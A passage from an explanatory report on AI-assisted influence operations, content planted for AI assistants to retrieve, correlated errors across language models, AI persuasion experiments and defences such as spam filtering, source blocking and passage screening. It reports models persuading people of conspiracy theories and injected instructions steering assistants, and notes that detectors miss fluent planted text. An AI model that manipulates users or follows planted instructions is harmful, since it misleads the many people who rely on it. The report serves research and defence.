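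Fake accounts can be traced because they have to act together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news websites, each paired with an account on X, that aroused suspicion when they published almost identical articles within three minutes. Looking for matching posts would not expose a single false comment among genuine ones, because no other comment would match it.

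The evidence of planted content is also split between companies. Reddit can see which account wrote a comment, but only the company behind the assistant can see which answers used it. In a bot campaign, the platform has records of both the accounts and their audience. AI companies can sometimes add to that evidence with what the operators typed into their models, and Meta found the network behind the fake think tank after OpenAI shared information about it.

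The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has weakened detection, because older bot farms revealed themselves by repeating the same patterns. Meta is more optimistic. It found the networks in its report through their behaviour, technical signs and links between accounts, none of which depends on how well a post is written. So these methods still catch some AI-assisted networks, but Meta can't count the ones it missed.

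Removing accounts often stops a bot campaign only temporarily. In July 2024, American authorities seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts belonging to an AI-enhanced Russian bot farm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024). Doppelganger, a different Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, was inactive for more than a month in early 2026. It returned in March with a new target, Hungary, shortly before an election there. By comparison, correcting a single page can be enough to stop a planted claim.

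### Did the Russian accounts of 2016 change votes?

The best-studied bot campaign is the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran before the 2016 US presidential election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly between April and the election and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines. This let them compare changes in each person's views with the number of Russian posts that person might have seen.

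The Russian campaign was huge by the usual measure, the number of people exposed to it. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of its posts in their timelines over eight months. Most of these posts appeared there because ordinary accounts the users followed had retweeted them. By election day, retweets accounted for 75 to 80% of exposures.

The posts made up a small part of what people saw. In the final month, the average user received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Even that average overstates what a typical user saw, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures and the median user received none. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. The campaign therefore mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump,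 its preferred candidate.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

The result for votes is less precise. The central estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, but the 90% interval ran from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points and Michigan by less. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a shift of 0.78 points among them would move the overall vote by only about 0.16 points.

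The study was observational, so it can't establish cause and effect. It also didn't cover Facebook, where up to 126 million users could have seen Russian content, and users may not have read every post that appeared in their timelines. Eady and colleagues add that such a campaign could succeed indirectly, through the reaction it provokes. Years of argument about Russian interference may have damaged trust in elections more than the posts did.

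### Accounts run by AI

Language models can now write the posts and operate the accounts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warned that groups of AI agents could coordinate without supervision, join online communities and fabricate consensus by imitating how people interact. Their paper is mainly a forecast, and they consider the outcome open.

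Parts of the prediction had come true by September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* summarises a *New York Times* investigation that traced thousands of AI-run accounts to Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and to private Israeli firms. The agents opened the accounts themselves and used them to post false information about politics.

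IntelEye, one of the firms, said that only about 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts it bought worked, and that its agents' comments were not very successful at increasing engagement. IntelEye calls the project defensive research, so it has reason to play down the effect. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, describes the full capabilities of such swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

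Simpler uses of AI are already routine in influence campaigns. Meta identified generative AI in every network it described in its 2026 report, up from occasional use a year earlier. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that campaigns had become faster and larger, although researchers had expected AI to make them more sophisticated.

More accounts don't necessarily bring a larger audience, as five of the networks that Meta removed show.

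| Origin of network | Accounts and pages removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, several countries targeted | 1,263 | 280,500 |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | 189,600 |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | 500 |
| Russia, the fake think tank | 24 | 400 |

These totals combine Facebook and Instagram, so they may count some followers twice, and Meta doesn't say how many were real people. Even so, the 35 accounts from Iran, some of which ran political meme pages, had more than 150 times as many followers as the 88 accounts from Ukraine and Bulgaria.

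A few accounts also mattered most in 2016, when 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in users' timelines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly attributes engagement in one case mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted, rather than to AI-generated content.

Anthropic and OpenAI rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic put a Kenyan operator who produced political tweets in batches of 50 in Category One. It put a commercial platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts, aimed mainly at Malaysia, in Category Two. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but those figures came from the operators' own software, which also generated artificial views.

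Most of the operations Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The operations with the widest real audiences reached them through state media, including a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast the material daily. Anthropic rated the operation behind those broadcasts Category Four.

One Iranian operation tried fake comments and planted articles at the same time, which allows a rough comparison. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. They also offered articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI rated the comments Category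 Two and the articles Category Four.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that, among the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The only one OpenAI rated Category Five was a Russian operation in Latin America. Its operators said they had sent schools in Lima a forged official email about events celebrating Ukraine, and matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

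Companies' reports cover only operations that someone caught, in some cases before they could build an audience, so they probably understate what a successful campaign can do. The companies may also have a stake in the subject. In June 2026, OpenAI said it had banned Chinese accounts that stirred up opposition to data centres in the United States. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* describes the effort as having achieved "basically nothing". In August, X reported 200,000 Chinese bots, of which about 200 posted against AI data centres, according to Moon's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026). OpenAI and the owner of X both need data centres, so they benefit if opposition to them looks foreign.

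### Which is more dangerous?

The findings on bot campaigns give some reasons to worry more about planted content. In 2016, the average user received about 4 Russian posts a day alongside about 140 from news media and politicians, but someone who asks an assistant gets one answer, and a planted claim may make up most of it. The Russian posts mainly reached people who already agreed with them, while people who ask an assistant a question often haven't made up their minds. The Iranian operation reached more people when it used the audience of established outlets, and planted content similarly benefits from an assistant's audience and credibility.

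Victims of planted content are also less able to help each other spot it. If fake residents flood a Facebook group, real residents can see the posts, compare suspicions and warn one another. Someone who gets a bad recommendation in a private conversation with an AI assistant has no way of knowing who else received it.

A bot campaign can raise a subject nobody was asking about. It can concentrate on one town or group of voters, harass a journalist, or make a fringe opinion look popular. Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned with this false consensus, which could affect people who never asked a question and don't remember any particular post.

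Planted claims may also be contradicted more often than posts in a feed, because an assistant will probably read the false page alongside several accurate ones unless the subject is obscure. If the claim depends on one page, the attacker can lose the whole audience when a moderator deletes that page or a newspaper publishes a correction that the assistant finds.

The answer therefore depends on what the attacker wants. Planted content looks more dangerous where reliable sources are scarce and people act on what they read, as with an obscure supplement or an airline's phone number. Fake accounts have a clearer advantage in changing which political subjects people talk about or how popular an opinion seems. Neither judgement rests on a direct comparison. The tests of planted content measured the assistants' answers, not what people later believed or did, so their results can't be compared with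 Eady and colleagues' result on votes.

### Where the two meet

An attacker can target people and chatbots with the same content. The promotional posts on r/biohackers, for example, could reach both chatbots and the forum's members.

The network of 70 fake news websites that Anthropic described shows the overlap on a larger scale. Anthropic traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that supported different political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. The network used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on and spread the material. The operators also designed the articles to help the sites rank higher in search engines, which many assistants use to find sources. Anthropic does not say that the operators meant to influence assistants.

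People and language models can both mistake repetition for confirmation. Anthropic also found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, using Claude to write stories that then appeared in several Russian and Moldovan outlets, as if each had confirmed them independently. The fake news site behind the Malaysian platform republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source, which removed the clue that a person or a model would need to recognize the repetition.

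The network behind the fake think tank posted fabricated research papers by invented authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Meta describes this as an attempt to make the network's claims look like scholarship. An assistant searching for research could also find the papers, and might give them more weight than a post from an unknown account.

When a campaign works in both ways, the usual measures can miss part of its effect. Anthropic rated the LKM network Category Two because few real people engaged with it. But an article with no human readers can still enter an assistant's answers, as some of Pravda's did, and counts of likes or followers don't include those answers. Banning the X accounts would also leave the websites online for search engines to find. To learn whether the 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo influenced assistants' answers, someone would have to ask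 assistants about the events in those articles and check where the answers came from.

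## How do error and bias spread when many people rely on one model?

If an assistant picks up a false article from a network like LKM's, many of the people who ask about the article's subject may get the same false answer. Some would also have heard something false if they had each asked a neighbour instead, but the neighbours would have made different mistakes.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

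Suppose a million people each ask an assistant one question, and each has a 1% chance of getting a false answer. On average 10,000 of them will get one, whether the errors are independent or shared. The difference is in how far the actual number can stray from that average. For $N$ people who each have an error probability of $p$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two people's errors, the variance of the number of false answers is

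$$\mathrm{Var} = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

Each person contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of people contributes $\rho$ times that amount. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | about 100 | Almost always between 9,700 and 10,300 false answers |
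| 0.1 | about 31,500 | Usually fewer than 10,000, occasionally hundreds of thousands |
| 1 (everyone fails together) | about 99,500 | No false answers 99 times in 100, a million the other time |

The middle row could arise if each user had a 32% chance of receiving a single shared answer and otherwise got a separate answer with its own 1% chance of error. About 6,800 people would then get a false answer if the shared answer was right, and about 323,000 if it was wrong. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to nearly 10,000, because it applies to every pair of users among a million people.

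Errors from real assistants are only partly correlated, because the same question doesn't always bring back the same pages or the same answer. If every false answer does the same small harm, the expected total harm doesn't depend on the correlation. Correlation matters more when people would otherwise correct one another.

Suppose the five members of Tarnwick's council vote on which date to put on a plaque at the lighthouse. If each consults a different source that is right 80% of the time, and the sources err independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five instead ask the same assistant, which is also right 80% of the time, and vote for the one answer it gives them, the vote will be unanimous but right only 80% of the time.

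### Algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many people or institutions rely on the same model, so its errors affect them all at once. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a sudden disaster.

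In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own evaluators. The algorithm can be more accurate than the evaluators, so that each firm gains by adopting it. But if both adopt it, they rely on the same ranking, including its mistakes, and their hires can be worse on average than if both had kept their less accurate evaluators.

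In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used the term outcome homogenisation for the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker they apply to. They proposed that shared components, such as training data or a common base model, make this more likely, but their results for shared base models were mixed.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a hiring market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and rightly rejected, so the difference overstates the harm.

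Theorists disagree about how much harm monoculture does overall. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that it can benefit applicants on average, because firms still fill about as many jobs and applicants with several offers can choose among them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare there. These models apply only partly to assistants, because people who ask for a fact, such as the age of a lighthouse, are not competing for it.

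### Would another assistant make the same mistake?

Checking an answer with a second company's assistant helps only if the two assistants make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' wrong answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because both people and models pick some wrong options more often than others.

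In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, below the best single model's 90.5%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier for connected web pages, nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

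People aren't fully independent either. Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8, though Kohli counted the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, which favours people over models.

A different company's model is more independent, but not by much. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what such a difference is worth. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the share of false claims that both accept is

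$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% at 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured almost exactly that drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model would therefore often help more than one from a different family.

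*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) came closest to measuring what happens when someone asks again. It gave eight open-weight models 6,000 questions and recorded how often a second answer repeated a wrong first answer.

| Source of the second answer | Repeated the wrong answer, depending on the task |
|---|---|
| Same model, same question | 41–77% |
| Same model, question put differently | 27–55% |
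| Model from a different family | 19–44% |

A second opinion from another model family thus exposed more than half of the errors, but the user would still have to notice the disagreement and find out which answer was right. Chejarla also tried accepting an answer only when the first model gave it again to a reworded question and a model from another family agreed. This rule accepted 70% of the answers, including 16% of the wrong ones.

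Gaps in training data may explain some shared errors. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied nonexistent software components that models refer to when writing Rust code. Of the invented modules, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented components, which depended more on context.

These tests mostly measured what models had learned in training, so they don't show whether two assistants would repeat claims from the same planted page. Products differ more in whether they repeat planted content. When tested on the same planted claims, the models in SearchGEO endorsed between 0% and 31% of them, depending on the model. Google's two search assistants also seldom cited the same sources. Switching assistants is therefore more likely to help against a planted page than against a mistake that many models learned from similar data.

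When a question has no single right answer, models may narrow the range of ideas people encounter. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found striking similarities in their responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest contained many different comparisons. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects tested.

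They also questioned how Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's similarity threshold, just because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither study collected human answers for comparison, so it isn't clear that models' answers are less varied than people's.

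### Injected slant and inherited bias

An assistant can mislead many people in the same direction without anyone planting anything. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump in the 2024 US election. In an experiment with American voters, the leaning in the models' answers correlated with a shift among neutral participants. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues deliberately gave chatbots a liberal or conservative bias without telling participants, and the chatbots influenced their political decisions.

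Bias from a planted page and bias from training may look the same to a user, but they spread differently. A planted page affects only the answers for which an assistant retrieves it, whereas a bias from training can affect every answer on a subject and may also be present in competing assistants. State-controlled news in the training data has something in common with both, since a government shaped the text but probably not to influence chatbots.

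In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that models from three companies shared a bias. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will make identical errors even if they have nothing else in common.

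Spiro suggests that the models inherited their biases from people. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters' errors followed a similar pattern across subjects, with a correlation of 0.87, but that figure is based on only five subject categories and falls just short of statistical significance.

### Do people check the answer?

A shared error does less damage if users catch it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

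The study was observational, so it can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Many people who didn't click may also have had no reason to, for instance if they only wanted a shop's opening hours.

People also check few references in experiments with chatbots. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants using ChatGPT hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any assistant tested. Most participants were satisfied with the answers, even from assistants with less accurate references.

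People differ widely in how often they check a chatbot's answers, and averages hide this. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions using a chatbot and could also consult other websites. The two largest groups were the 82 people who looked at outside sources for every question and the 63 who never did. Those who always check might catch a planted claim and report it, which would help everyone else, but none of these studies looked for that.

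### Do people adopt a slant?

Early evidence came from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. The assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

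*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News (*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*) that neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift in attitudes.

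*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to reading a slanted search answer. In it, 2,004 people saw mock results pages on four disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and the rest had none. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

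The abstract also reports effects on what people intended to do and on the policies they supported. In the separate comparisons, only summaries that stressed harms had a clear effect on both. Summaries that stressed benefits had effects of 0.09 and 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

Conversations have larger effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

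A single 200-word message moved opinions by about 7 points, so a conversation wasn't necessary for much of the effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI had larger effects on voters in three countries than political video advertisements usually achieve. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can also persuade people to act, such as by signing a petition. But Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the 2025 study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it's unclear how far the result applies outside an experiment.

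AI models can persuade people of false claims about as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed. Their belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily, but GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused.

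### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Most of these experiments showed people a persuasive text or conversation, which they may never encounter in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

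Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues had added economic news and conversation starters to the assistant, but the subject still seldom came up. Only a third of the group had encountered the argument after five weeks, and 60% had by the end. If the argument affected only the people who encountered it, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations, still far less than the open conversation did.

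Planted content usually doesn't depend on the conversation turning to its subject by chance, because the user has already asked about it. Another test in the same study is closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

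These studies mostly measured political opinions, which people already hold and may defend. Someone who asks for an airline's phone number has no earlier opinion to defend and will probably dial whatever number the assistant gives. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested people on a low-stakes task, judging whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants changed their answer in 33% of the trials where a biased AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased as a result.

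No study in this group tracked a planted claim from a web page, through an assistant's answer, to a user's action. The effect of planted content on people has to be inferred from separate studies of assistants and of their users.

### When answers return as sources

A false answer can remain in circulation after the page it came from is gone if someone publishes it. Suppose the café owner's blog is the only page that dates the lighthouse to 1702, and an assistant repeats the date to a travel writer, who puts it in an article. The next user's assistant finds two pages that seem to agree, although the article's date came from the blog through the assistant.

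Several parts of this loop have happened. *GhostCite* (2026) documents invalid references, of the sort that language models invent, in published research papers. This is the step from an answer to a publication. The return step, from published content to an assistant, occurred when Grok searched the web for its surname and adopted one from a meme about its own earlier posts. That is close to a full loop, but the meme was a joke about the posts and did not appear to confirm a false fact. There seems to be no documented case in which an assistant's false answer was republished and then led an assistant to treat the claim as independently supported.

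Such a loop would grow if each false page led, on average, to more than one new false page. Suppose a false page gets into 10,000 answers, and one answer in 20,000 leads to a new page that assistants retrieve just as often. The first page would then lead to an average of half a new page, then a quarter, and so on, so the average total, including the original, would never exceed two. If one answer in 5,000 led to a new page, each page would lead to two more, and the claim would spread until a correction or better sources stopped it. Nobody has measured how often answers actually lead to new pages.

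One result from Costello and colleagues suggests that people may not often pass on conspiracy theories that an AI assistant argues for. Arguing for a theory had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, whereas arguing against it had a large effect. A travel writer who copies a date from an assistant's answer is a different case, because doing so doesn't feel like taking a position.

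Some papers warn of broader effects than the evidence shows. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible future in which AI systems report news that other AI systems then absorb and spread. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) discusses "knowledge collapse", a gradual narrowing of the information available to people, as a potential result of relying on similar models. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) considers what happens when millions of people let a few models form their beliefs for them, but leaves the direction of the effects open.

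Spiro tested whether ChatGPT's launch pulled human forecasts towards AI models' answers, and found no evidence that it did. On 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

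### What a shared model can put right

Shared errors can be easier to notice and fix than scattered ones. Thousands of people saw Grok's remarks about South Africa, and a single change stopped the remarks for everyone. If a million people had each been mistaken separately, each would have needed a separate correction. This advantage is greatest when the error is conspicuous, since a plausible but wrong date for a lighthouse could go unnoticed for years.

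When answers vary, it is less likely that everyone gets the same error. In one study cited by *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), whether an AI Overview appeared was inconsistent across repeated searches 33% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse. But variation can also delay a fix, because a developer who tries the question only once may get a correct answer and miss the error.

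An assistant can also spread accurate beliefs to many people at once. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. When NPR tested chatbots and search engines on false claims from state propaganda, the chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often. A shared model should be compared with the sources people would otherwise use, which for many would be the same first page of search results.

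Correcting a model doesn't help people who have already received the false answer and don't ask again. A correction can work if it reaches them. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a model argued for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its own false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

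## What reduces the manipulation, and at what cost?

A correction helps only the people who see it, so most defences aim to stop a false answer before it appears. Planted text works only if a search returns the page and the model then treats the text as true or follows its instructions. Partial defences at different steps can be more effective in combination. The open-source agent Co-STORM named a planted product in about 31% of its reports. Halving both how often searches returned the altered page and how often the agent then named the product would cut that to about 8%.

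| Defence | Injected instructions | Planted claims | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing spam from search | Partly | Partly | Honest pages removed by mistake |
| Leaving out user-generated pages | Yes, on those pages | Yes, on those pages | Loss of first-hand experience |
| Screening retrieved text | Partly | Weakly | Extra computing and false alarms |
| Separating instructions from data | Partly | No | Changes to models and software |
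| Training against injected instructions | Mostly | Little | Harmless requests refused |
| Defensive prompts | Partly | Partly | Genuine products may be rejected |
| Checking that sources are independent | No | Yes, where other sources exist | True but obscure claims rejected |
| Warnings and labels | Partly | Partly | Less trust in accurate answers |
| Later correction | Yes | Yes | Too late for people who have already acted |

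### Removing spam from search

When a search engine drops a page, it protects every assistant that relies on its results, whatever the page contains. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover AI answers in Search, but created no new rules. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the old and new definitions of spam. The old one covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Search "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Google made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search, according to its *Latest documentation updates* (2026).

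Google's search policy bans text that visitors can't easily see and that exists only to manipulate search engines, which would cover many hidden injections. It also bans mass-produced pages of little value, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or not appear in the results at all.

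These rules are harder to apply to a single planted claim, because they mostly describe techniques rather than falsehoods. The café owner's blog, which gives the wrong date for the lighthouse, is one visible page on the owner's own site. Only the general ban on manipulating AI answers could apply, and to enforce it Google would have to know that the date was false and why the owner published it.

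No published test seems to compare Google's AI answers before and after the clarification. The BBC's Thomas Germain, who planted the hot-dog ranking, found someone else using the same trick on the day of the change.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, made a similar promise when it opened its own search service to developers on 17 October 2026, saying the service would filter out search cheating, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. Xunkong (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* ("Time is running out for GEO: AI recommendations need to be more trustworthy"), cautions that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can recognise all manipulation, but also points out that AI companies have a commercial reason to try. Someone who asks an assistant to choose a robot vacuum cleaner wants fewer advertisements, and may leave if the answer turns out to be one.

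### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

An assistant can also exclude pages that the public can write to. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, for all 176 questions. Their attack relied on text planted on such platforms, so blocking them stops it by definition. The experiment measured the drawbacks of blocking them.

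Co-STORM didn't search for replacements. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports were 6% shorter, with 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of the sources' diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

According to the paper's abstract, blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grades mainly reflect how well the model writes, and that the other measure misses what is distinctive about first-person accounts. If so, the size of the loss is unknown because the experiment did not capture it.

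The loss probably varies by question. Someone trying to cancel an internet contract may learn more from former customers than from the provider's website, but a forum isn't needed to find the age of a lighthouse. Agents that read few pages, such as OmniThink with about six per question, might lose more than Co-STORM did. OpenAI Deep Research would probably lose little because it rarely cites forums and similar pages.

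A list of blocked sites protects only against the sites on it. Scammers put false airline numbers on hacked government and university websites, which few people would think to block. The same claim may also appear on sites that aren't blocked. When the Global Disinformation Index excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that agreed with Kremlin claims barely changed.

In Cheng's report on the Apollo-9 exposé, Song Xiangqing of the Commerce Economy Association of China proposed the reverse, a "white list" of trusted sources. Such a list would keep out far more planted text, but it would also exclude honest businesses that nobody had added, such as a café in Tarnwick.

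### Screening each passage

A finer filter would judge each retrieved passage separately. One common method measures how predictable a text is to a language model, because some attacks on closed collections use automatically optimised text that reads like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 300 forum snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary snippets of the same length.

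Each detector's score was the probability that it could tell a random planted snippet from a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The three detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68, but the difference they found was that the planted text was more fluent than real users' comments. A filter that removes odd-sounding text would therefore have discarded genuine comments and kept planted ones.

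Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because planted text is rare. Suppose that one forum comment in 1,000 is planted, and that a detector catches 90% of planted comments but also flags 5% of genuine ones (all invented figures). Then

$$\Pr[\text{planted} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

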